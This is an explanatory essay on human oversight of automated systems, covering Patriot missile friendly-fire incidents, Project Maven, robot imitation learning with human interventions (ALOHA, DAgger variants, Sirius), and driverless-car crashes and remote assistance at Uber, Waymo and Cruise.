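Operators of the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles, had much less to do than a drone crew. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of experience with the system as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless stopped by an operator, who can also abort the missile in flight. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic mode is a step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

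The Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to identify. The Army at first advised against using the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step of an interception.

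On the night of March 22, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their radar for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently coming straight at them. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired, following their rules of engagement. The target was a British Tornado descending toward its base in Kuwait, and both men aboard died.

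The battery crew's display showed the software's conclusion but little that would help them question it. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado fit them. If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and could not easily get a second opinion. The Tornado's identification equipment also had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about.

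Commanders then tried to add a pause by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference later produced a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley says the officer meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F-18. The missile hit the plane and killed its pilot. The officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An overseer needs to know the machine's current state as well as what it has detected, and the added safeguard had made that state harder to track.

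The Defense Science Board (2005) identified three shortfalls. The identification equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air-defense systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. The board recommended more operator oversight and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

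The board also judged the Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, and Patriots mistakenly fired on them only twice. But there were so few enemy missiles that these two mistakes made friendly fire 18 percent of Patriot engagements, the figure given by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. A supervisor who trusted the system because it was nearly always right overall would have badly underestimated how often it was wrong when it was about to fire.

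More human control would not have prevented every mistake. In a third incident the board examined, the pilot of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, and is less confident than the board that operators can provide the missing control. After the first Gulf War, the Army cut training and put less experienced people in the crews. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers trained mainly on ballistic missiles had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air. Given these problems and the complacency found in laboratory studies, Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The formal requirement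 for "positive human control", a forerunner of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, did not help much, because officials could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body" at the console.

Taking authority away from the machine also created a risk. After the F-18 incident, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, so the rule effectively removed the Patriot from the war. Hawley calls it lucky that no more missiles came. He still favors a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, because people could not approve each shot fast enough.

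### From watching video to checking boxes

Meanwhile, drone crews had produced more video than analysts could watch. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon official in charge of dealing with the backlog, said the analysts stared at screens for 6 to 11 hours at a time (AIwire, 2017). Mackworth's observers had begun to fail after half an hour.

In April 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven to have software find objects in the video. The Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End* describes an initial list of 38 classes of objects, chosen especially for the fight against the Islamic State. Analysts and engineers cleaned up the stored footage, and a contractor helped label it, so that algorithms could learn each class from examples. Four small companies then built competing algorithms from the same data. The first went to the Middle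 East that December, to work on video from the ScanEagle reconnaissance drone, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

The software learned from these recordings and from labels people added later. It did not need the pilots' control movements, so the recordings were not demonstrations in the sense used for delivery robots. Maven could therefore take over part of the watching while people still flew the drones. Ukrainian developers later trained software on combat footage for drones that steer themselves into a target.

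Maven drew a box around each object on an analyst's screen and showed a confidence level. The analyst's job began to shift from searching the image to checking the software's suggestions. This could plausibly help prevent a failure like the one in Kabul, where a child was visible and nobody noticed. It would have helped less in Uruzgan, where screeners had already spotted the children but other people disputed the finding and dismissed it. Analysts who check the software's suggestions are also susceptible to automation bias.

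The project's leaders had somewhat different hopes for the time saved. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, wanted one analyst to do two or three times as much work. In OTH's *Interview with Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan* (2018), Shanahan said he wanted analysts to spend the time thinking, including about views that contradicted their own, and warned against pulling people out too early. He also expected an awkward start, in which analysts would keep staring at the screen even though the software was tracking objects perfectly well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military intelligence users, but their praise is not a measure of how many wrong boxes they accepted.

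Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". In the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026, Maven, by then supplied by the software company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

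## 2011 to 2024: recorded demonstrations become robot control policies

Robotics laboratories, unlike Project Maven, recorded the operator's commands along with the video, which let them train software to issue those commands itself. By 2023 a university team could do this with webcams, 3D-printed parts and about ten minutes of recordings per task.

### From an operator's hands to a policy

*Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes ALOHA, a teleoperation rig that cost less than $20,000 to build. The operator moved two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms matched them joint by joint. Four webcams filmed the work, two of them from the followers' wrists.

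The computer saved the camera images and the joint positions of the leaders and followers 50 times a second. The images and follower positions were what the robot sensed, and the leader positions were the operator's command. The researchers needed the leader positions because the gap between leader and follower sets the force. If a lid stops the follower's finger while the operator keeps squeezing, the motors push harder, but a log of the follower alone would show only a finger resting on a lid. The three streams also have to be synchronized, because if the images ran a tenth of a second late, every command would be paired with an image from five steps earlier.

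Zhao and colleagues then trained a policy to predict the operator's next commands from the images and joint positions. This is behavioral cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The training software compares each prediction with what the operator did and adjusts the policy to reduce the difference. Nobody has to specify the goal, such as opening the cup. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, trace the method to researchers in the 1980s who used it to keep a car in its lane.

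Fifty demonstrations of a task lasted about ten minutes in total, or about 30,000 examples at fifty steps a second. The researchers kept the version of the policy that made the smallest errors on recordings held back from training, and let it send commands to the followers' motors. The policy opened a small condiment cup or slotted a battery into place 80 to 90 percent of the time.

When a control policy replaces the operator as the source of commands, the robot's cameras, motors and commands stay the same. The operator, who used to control every movement, now controls none unless the engineers have built a way to take over.

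### Why copying alone goes wrong

A policy can predict an operator's commands accurately and still fail at the task, because its own actions determine which images it receives next. If a skilled operator always lines up the gripper properly, the recordings don't show what to do when it is a centimeter off. Once the gripper drifts that far, the images no longer resemble the training data, so the policy makes more mistakes and the gripper drifts further. Researchers call this compounding error.

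*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010; presented at a conference in 2011) gives an upper limit on the damage. Suppose a task takes T steps, and each step is scored from 0 (fine) to 1 (completely wrong). In the situations the expert visits, the policy chooses a different action from the expert with average probability e. In the worst case, the policy never recovers from its first mistake, and every step from then on scores 1.

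Take T = 100 and e = 0.001, so the policy agrees with the expert 99.9 percent of the time. Over 100 steps the chances of a mistake add up to 0.1. If all of that risk falls on the first step, the policy has a one-in-ten chance of losing all 100 steps, for an expected extra cost of 10. In general, the total risk is e × T and the most a mistake can cost is T, so

extra cost ≤ e × T².

If the risk is the same at every step, the same reasoning gives about half that total, 5.05. Either way, doubling the length of a task can roughly quadruple the total. This is an upper limit, and the increase is smaller for many tasks.

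Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a racing game whose track floats in space. A policy cloned from a person's driving kept falling off the track, and training on more laps did not help because the laps were all much alike. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The policy that copied it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position for which it had no example.

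Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that the squared growth is not inevitable. The growth can be linear in T if the policy is trained with log loss, which penalizes it for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. This result requires that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and that the same policy is used at every step. The researchers still think that corrections during the task probably help in practice, for reasons that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to capture.

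Robot arms are a harder case because a joint angle can take any value, so a policy can almost never match the demonstrated angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, showed that the error of a simple, smooth policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems where the effect of a small nudge quickly dies away. More complex policies can avoid this growth, as can recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations. Action chunking, which Zhao and colleagues used in ALOHA, is one such technique. The policy predicts a sequence of commands at once, so there are fewer decisions at which errors can build up. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies chunking together with more exploratory recording. However, Simchowitz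 and colleagues found that if the system itself is unstable, no method can avoid the exponential growth by learning from recordings alone.

Copying an operator's demonstrations can work, and in ALOHA it often did. But agreement with the operator's recordings is weak evidence that a policy is safe to run by itself. A manager who sees 99.9 percent agreement should ask whether it was measured only in situations the operator recorded or also in those the policy meets when it runs by itself.

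### Labeling the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy was an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on ordinary demonstrations. They then let it act, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat. In the racing game, the policy stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

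The bound improves because the policy has now practiced on situations of its own making. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Then

extra cost ≤ u × e × T.

If the expert can recover from any mistake while losing at most one step, u is 1, and the example gives 1 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.1, compared with 10 for copying alone.

This comparison overstates DAgger's advantage a little. In the first calculation, e is the error rate in situations the expert encounters. In the second, it is the error rate in situations the policy encounters, which may be much harder to reduce to 0.001. If a mistake cannot be undone, as when a robot drops a glass, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again 10. The full guarantee for DAgger also adds a constant, which could easily be larger than 0.1, and requires many rounds of training. *Physical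 AI* (2026), a survey of the field, cautions that these bounds do not guarantee how a policy trained on limited data will perform.

Experiments support the basic idea, though. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) compares two policies, each trained on 26,373 labels. The one that learned only from the teacher's runs succeeded 66.7 percent of the time, while the one that also learned from situations the learner had reached succeeded 87.8 percent. Giving the first policy more than four times as many labels raised its success rate to only 78.8 percent.

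DAgger gave engineers a practical reason, unrelated to accountability, to keep a person involved after the policy had started to act. That reason gets weaker as the policy improves. When Kelly and colleagues trained a driving policy with a related method, they collected fewer labels than planned in the last round because the policy was avoiding trouble without help.

### Who decides when a person takes over

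In DAgger's simplest form, a human expert labels the policy's mistakes, but the expert's corrections never reach the controls. Kelly and colleagues argue that people can steer well only if they feel the machine respond. Another form of DAgger lets the expert steer some of the time, but it switches between expert and policy at random, with weighted odds. The switching can feel like a lag in the controls, and people tend to overcorrect for it.

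In their alternative, Human-Gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the policy drives until the human sees it getting into danger and takes over. The human then has sole control until they choose to hand it back, and only these recoveries go into the training data. The researchers tried this on a real car steering around simulated obstacles, with a separate safety driver on watch. In the test, the behavioral cloning policy left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test involved too little driving to establish much.

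An operator can take over a robot arm in this way with a simple hand controller, but leader arms like ALOHA's make it harder. When a policy moves the followers, the leaders stay where the operator left them, and grabbing them could make the robot jerk to a new position. *RoboCopilot* (Wu, Shentu and colleagues, 2025) puts motors in the leader arms so that they move with the robot and an operator can take hold at any moment. On a part-moving task, a policy trained on 20 ordinary demonstrations succeeded 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 91.7 percent when half of the 20 came from interventions.

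In HG-DAgger, a person decides when to take control from the policy, but has to watch all the time and react quickly. Kelly and colleagues say the method is unsuitable where people cannot do this. The vigilance experiments suggest that people cannot do it in many jobs, especially once the policy rarely goes wrong.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes software that hands control to a person when the robot's situation is too novel or too risky. The software estimates both at every step. It measures novelty by how much several policies, trained on different samples of the data, disagree. It measures risk by estimating how likely the robot is to finish the task from where it is. If either estimate crosses a threshold, the person gets control. The software takes control back once the person's actions are close to what the policy would have done and the estimated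 risk is low.

On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, behavioral cloning succeeded in 24 of 100 trials, HG-DAgger in 57 and ThriftyDAgger in 73. When a person was available to help, the HG-DAgger and ThriftyDAgger policies both succeeded in all 20 trials, so the software was requesting help in the right places. Ten volunteers then each supervised three simulated robots. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots, which completed an average of 5.1 tasks. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a memory game until a robot called, and the robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks. The volunteers also reported less frustration and mental effort with ThriftyDAgger. People supervising several machines may well be better off being called when needed than having to watch them all.

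But the robot's software then controls when anyone oversees the robot. Until the software calls for help, the algorithm has no step that lets a person take over, even if they notice a problem, and a person busy with something else has no information about the robot. As with the delivery robot that waits for help, a wrong estimate can mean no call when a person is most needed. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only in situations similar to those in its training data, and use the novelty estimate to cover the rest.

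The thresholds also depend on how much help is available. A user sets a budget, such as requests in one percent of time steps, and the software sets each threshold so that about one percent of the situations the robot has met so far exceed it. A situation therefore counts as risky if it ranks above about 99 percent of those the robot has met, however dangerous it actually is. Once its thresholds had adjusted, a robot that was in danger most of the time would request help about as rarely as a safe one. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be much lower at night, when fewer operators are available. A robot might then request help at noon but not at midnight in the same situation.

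One improvement is to have a separate program, rather than the policy itself, decide when to call a person. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a program that estimates from camera images how much of the task is done. It calls a person when progress falls sharply or stalls, and it stays the same while the policy learns. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the resulting policies did better than ThriftyDAgger's on three, including block stacking (80 percent success against 55), and slightly worse on one. ThriftyDAgger had often called for help during runs that were going well. However, the separate program reacts only after something has started to go wrong, sometimes several seconds after, and Li and colleagues say this limits its use in high-risk settings.

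A system can also let both the person and the software switch control. Kelly and colleagues describe an older method, Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the expert could step in at any time and the robot could ask for help. They disliked it because the robot's requests brought back the abrupt switching they wanted to avoid. It still seems the better design for oversight, because a person can step in when the software fails to ask for help. But they may do so less often once the machine has been reliable, because people then monitor it less closely.

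### Treating interventions as evidence

An intervention also contains information about the robot's behavior just before it. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues used this information in a system called Sirius, described in *Robot Learning on the Job* (2023). Sirius was an early version of the learning from corrections that companies would use in commercial robots in 2025 and 2026. A person watched the robot work and took over when it was about to fail. The researchers considered letting the robot decide when the person should take over, but left that decision to the person to ensure that tasks succeeded and people could trust the system.

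Sirius sorts every recorded step into one of four classes: the original demonstrations, interventions, ordinary robot actions, and the 15 robot actions just before each intervention. Those 15 actions take about two seconds, roughly the operator's reaction time. Sirius gives them no weight in training, on the assumption that they led to the problem the operator had to correct. It raises interventions to half of the training data by weighting each step by its class's target share divided by its actual share. If interventions make up 5 percent of the recorded steps, each intervention step counts ten times.

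The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated tasks (fitting a nut over a peg and hanging a tool on a hook) and two real ones (placing gears on shafts and packing coffee pods). After three rounds of work and retraining, its policies had the highest success rates on all four tasks, beating the best earlier methods by 8 percent in simulation and 27 percent on real robots. The human and robot together completed every task, and the human's share of the work fell from round to round. Each task had only one operator, so the results may partly reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

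The method relies heavily on that operator's attention. If the operator doesn't intervene, the robot's actions stay in the training data as acceptable behavior. A tired operator who takes four seconds to react instead of two leaves the first two seconds of the mistake in the data. If the operator misses the mistake, all of it stays in. Poor supervision can therefore make the next policy worse, even though the policy appears better because the operator intervenes less often.

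Liu and colleagues also tested ways to save storage, and deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first worked best. On the nut task, they kept only 500 of more than 3,000 runs, and the policy did as well as or better than one trained on all of them. But an accident investigator would want the deleted runs, because they would include mistakes that nobody noticed. The investigator would also need them to work out how often the operator intervened. A company that uses this method should keep a separate archive.

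### What a demonstration leaves out

ALOHA's training data consisted of images, joint positions and commands. It did not include the operator's identity, the instructions they had or whether they agreed to this use of their work. A laboratory may keep consent forms and a work schedule separately, but training does not require them and the policy contains no record of them.

The operator's reasons are also missing from the log. Suppose the pilot of a delivery robot stops at a curb because a child nearby is looking at a phone. The log shows a picture and a speed of zero. A policy trained on it might connect the stop with the child, but also with the curb or a van parked behind the child, just as the husky classifier in the first section relied on snow. Some reasons are not in the picture at all. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations* (2022) points out that people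 also act on memory, so the same person may do different things in what looks like the same situation. Kelly and colleagues similarly assume in their equations that the human knows the full state of the world, while the policy gets only a limited observation of it.

Demonstrations record even less about an operator's refusals. A pilot who decides against cutting across a playground records only an ordinary detour, and one who declines a whole trip records nothing. The data contain what operators did, with no examples labelled as things they would not do. A policy trained on them may still avoid playgrounds if the operators always did, but nothing in the data distinguishes a firm rule from a habit.

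Investigators of the Uruzgan strike could follow the drone crew's thinking because they had a transcript of what people said. The kind of demonstration recorded in robotics would have shown how the crew flew the drone, but would not have included their conversation.

Instructions to operators can shape a dataset without appearing in it. *Learning Bimanual Manipulation via Action Chunking and Inter-Arm Coordination with Transformers* (2025) reports that operators of an ALOHA rig moved slowly to improve precision and the quality of the data. Someone with only the recordings could not tell whether the task required slow movement, the operators were nervous or the researchers had asked them to move slowly. A policy trained on the recordings would probably be slow too. The same could happen with a more dangerous instruction, such as an employer's order to keep moving unless a pedestrian is directly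 in the way.

Pooling data further separates the engineers who train a policy from the operators who recorded the demonstrations. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined more than a million recorded robot runs, from 22 types of robot, in a project involving 21 institutions. Sharing on this scale helps laboratories that could never record so much themselves. But an operator who agreed to stack blocks for one university's experiment may not have expected the recording to help train other people's robots, and the engineers training those robots may have no practical way to ask.

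### Tracing an action back to people

When a remotely driven robot hits someone, investigators can ask the pilot what happened. A policy's action usually can't be traced to one operator, because training adjusts the whole policy a little for each recorded step. If half the operators passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a simple policy that averages their commands would drive straight into it, which none of them did. More sophisticated policies can pick a side, but no operator made that choice for the obstacle in front of the robot. In ALOHA, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy a "style" variable to capture differences in how people did a task, and set it to zero when the robot worked alone, so the robot acted in a kind of middle style that may not have matched any operator's.

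Other people also shaped the action. An engineer decided that interventions should make up half of the training data, another set the budget for calling a human, and a manager approved the release. Any of them could meet the tracing condition from the first section, but they cannot understand what a policy has learned without knowing where its data came from.

Better logs could recover much of this, and some systems already record part of what is needed. Sirius marks whether the human or the robot acted at each step. HG-DAgger records how uncertain the policy was at each takeover. The handles in Wu and colleagues' rig have buttons for saving data and resetting the robot, so operators can choose what to contribute. A fuller log would add a code for the operator, the instructions in force and the terms of the operator's consent. For a working robot, it would also include the policy version,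 the thresholds for calling a person and any unanswered calls. Most of this would need recording only once per demonstration or shift, and would take up almost no space compared with the video.

Reasons are harder to collect. An operator can't explain fifty commands a second, but could explain each intervention aloud in a sentence afterward. The volunteers who used ThriftyDAgger intervened about eight times in a session, so this would not have taken them long. A button for declining a task or maneuver would add refusals to the data too.

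After an accident, an engineer with such a log could look up the most similar demonstrations and check who recorded them and under what instructions. The engineer could also retrain the policy without one group of recordings and see whether it still made the mistake. Retraining a large policy would be slow and costly, and would show only whether those recordings contributed to the mistake, not what the operators intended. An operator's spoken reason can also be wrong, because people sometimes make up an explanation for a quick reaction afterwards.

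If a company records who made each demonstration, it could use the log to blame a poorly paid operator for a recording made two years earlier, even though a manager decided to let the robot work alone. Operators' codes should therefore stay sealed unless an investigator needs them, while the name of whoever approved each version of the policy should be easy to find.

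## 2018 to 2025: driverless cars replace the safety driver with remote staff

Companies testing driverless cars on public streets could not let a car fail and learn from the correction, as a laboratory can with a robot arm, so they put a safety driver behind the wheel to watch the software and take over when necessary. Within a few years, some had removed the safety driver and hired remote staff, often hundreds of miles away, to answer queries from the car's software.

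### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car was on its second lap of a test route and hit her at 39 miles per hour. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

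| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
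| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software had detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

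Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily, so in an emergency the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator during that second. If the maximum braking allowed by the design could still prevent a collision, the car then braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because the design did not permit hard braking just to reduce the severity of a collision.

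The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its factory system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

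That left only the operator, who was alone in the car. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and for about a third of the time the car was moving, she looked down toward where she had put it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before. When police recreated the scene at the same time of night, an officer in the car could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

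### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The person protects the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside from the force of a crash. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who suddenly had to fly an airliner by hand when its autopilot disconnected in 2009.

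The Tempe operator had more control than those pilots. She had a clear view of the road and more than five seconds to react, and she could have overridden the software at once by touching the brake or the wheel. She had also completed at least three weeks of training, and company rules forbade using a phone at the wheel.

The term fits better if control includes working conditions that let a person stay attentive. The operator had already completed this route 73 times with the software driving, and the vigilance experiments suggest that attention declines during such repetitive monitoring. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. It then cut the crew to one so it could run more cars, and that person also had to record unusual events. Managers had video of their operators but rarely checked it unless someone reported a problem. Even so, in the eleven months to February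 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule.

After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, removed the one-second delay and worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking system on. The company could have made changes like these earlier. The operator could have put the phone away, but had no control over staffing, monitoring or the braking systems.

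The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. This is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone, because the operator was partly at fault, but she alone faced criminal punishment for a failure to which several parties had contributed.

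### California's disengagement reports

Arizona had no process for reviewing a company's safety plans before it tested cars on public roads. California did more to oversee testing, and it also required companies to report every disengagement to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each year. A disengagement happens when the software detects a failure and gives up control, or when safety requires the driver to take over immediately. The published figures appeared to show how much each company's cars still needed a driver.

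Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. In the 2019 reports, the Chinese company Baidu ranked first with about 18,000 miles, followed by Waymo with about 13,000 and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, with about 12,000. But Baidu had driven only about 108,000 miles and had six disengagements, while Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles and had 110. With so few disengagements, luck alone could easily have halved or doubled Baidu's figure.

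Cruise's Kyle Vogt criticized the ranking in a 2020 essay, *The Disengagement Myth*, even though it favored his company. One of his objections was that companies drove in very different places. A thousand miles on wide suburban roads are much easier than a thousand in central San Francisco, so a company could improve its score by choosing easier streets or by doing its difficult testing in another state.

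Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. A driver may take over out of courtesy to another road user, or because the car is being slow. Google's car project, which later became Waymo, counted 69 safety takeovers by drivers in its first report, and estimated from simulations that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. A company could make its software look safer by counting fewer takeovers, or by encouraging its drivers to wait longer before stepping in. Waiting longer would make testing more dangerous.

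An inattentive safety driver also improves the disengagement rate, because she takes over less often. Under California's rules, the Tempe operator's last-moment grab at the wheel would have counted as one disengagement, and the minutes she spent looking down would have counted as automated driving with no disengagements.

The reports still gave the public a description of each event, and if one company's results improved steadily on the same streets, that probably reflected real progress. But they covered only test driving, not commercial service, and they left out requests to remote staff as long as the software kept control of the car. A company could accurately report tens of thousands of miles between disengagements while its cars asked a person for help every few miles. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing the reports with more specific ones on problems such as system failures and stranded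 cars.

### How a car asks for help

Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Cruise began driverless rides in San Francisco in 2021 and started charging for them in 2022. Remote staff did not watch each car continuously, so both companies relied on the car to signal when it needed help.

In a May 2024 blog post, Waymo compared its remote assistance system to phoning a friend. *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention From* (Tangermann, 2026) recounts that the software sends a request to a "fleet response" agent when it encounters something unusual. For example, traffic cones may seem to close the lane ahead but leave a gap wide enough for a car. The agent looks at live video from the car's exterior cameras and can tell the software that the lane is closed, choose another lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path.

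The software then determines how to use the answer, and it does all the steering and braking. If the answer doesn't match what the software detects, the newsletter Changing Lanes says, the car can send the question again, or reject the guidance and stay in its safe state. The newsletter says that remote staff at two Chinese companies, Baidu and WeRide, drive the cars themselves instead.

In its 2026 post *Advice, not control*, Waymo says its remote agents advise the cars and do not control them. Koopman replies in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that these agents are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. The two sides are partly talking about different things. Waymo is right that the agents do not work the controls, which makes this remote assistance under the definition used here. But if an agent can tell whether a lane is open and the software cannot,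 the agent's answer may determine where the car goes. Mistakes, delays and staffing became public issues in 2026.

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise staff were helping its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Vogt replied online that the cars got remote assistance 2 to 4 percent of the time, and that many requests ended before a person looked at them because the cars asked early. Cruise told CNBC that a car started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, that staff answered more than 98 percent of sessions within three seconds, and that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

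These numbers are consistent with each other. At an average of 12 miles per hour, a car takes about 22 minutes to cover four and a half miles, and 3 percent of that is 40 seconds. That is a plausible length for a request if most are simple confirmations. By the fan-out formula, an assistant whose cars each needed help 2 to 4 percent of the time could handle 25 to 50 cars if requests never overlapped. Cruise's ratio left some slack for overlapping requests.

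However, the figures don't count the times a car should have requested remote help and didn't, which was the problem on the night of October 2, 2023.

### The Cruise crash

That evening a woman crossed a street in central San Francisco against the signal. She passed in front of an empty Cruise car and stopped in the next lane, where a human driver in a Nissan hit her, threw her into the Cruise car's path and fled. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

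Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car could have avoided the pedestrian by braking when she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before the impact, but it did not command braking until half a second later. Exponent also found that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided her either.

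The car moved a second time because its software misclassified the collision. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision but could pull over after a less serious one. Just before the impact, the laser sensors used to locate a collision could detect only the woman's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore began to pull over to reach a minimal risk condition. It was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software did not detect this because of an error in its map.

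The car reached 7.7 miles per hour with the woman underneath. It stopped because her body was interfering with a wheel and the software detected a fault in the car's motion, but the software never identified a person there. Without that fault, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known about the impact and would not have driven on without checking.

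Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the report's separate timelines to show what remote staff could have done. Contractors at a center in Arizona had connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, with slightly delayed video and sound. By then the car was already moving. It had not waited for their advice, and its design did not require it to. The contractors had better information than almost anyone else at the company, but they could not have stopped the car from setting off.

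Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise had a reason to keep its cars out of the way, because it had faced harsh criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic and emergency crews. But a short wait would have had little downside here. If staff answered nearly every request within three seconds, a person could have been looking at the scene almost immediately while the car stayed still. Cruise later recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a crash like this one, a safer default that did not depend on anyone answering in time.

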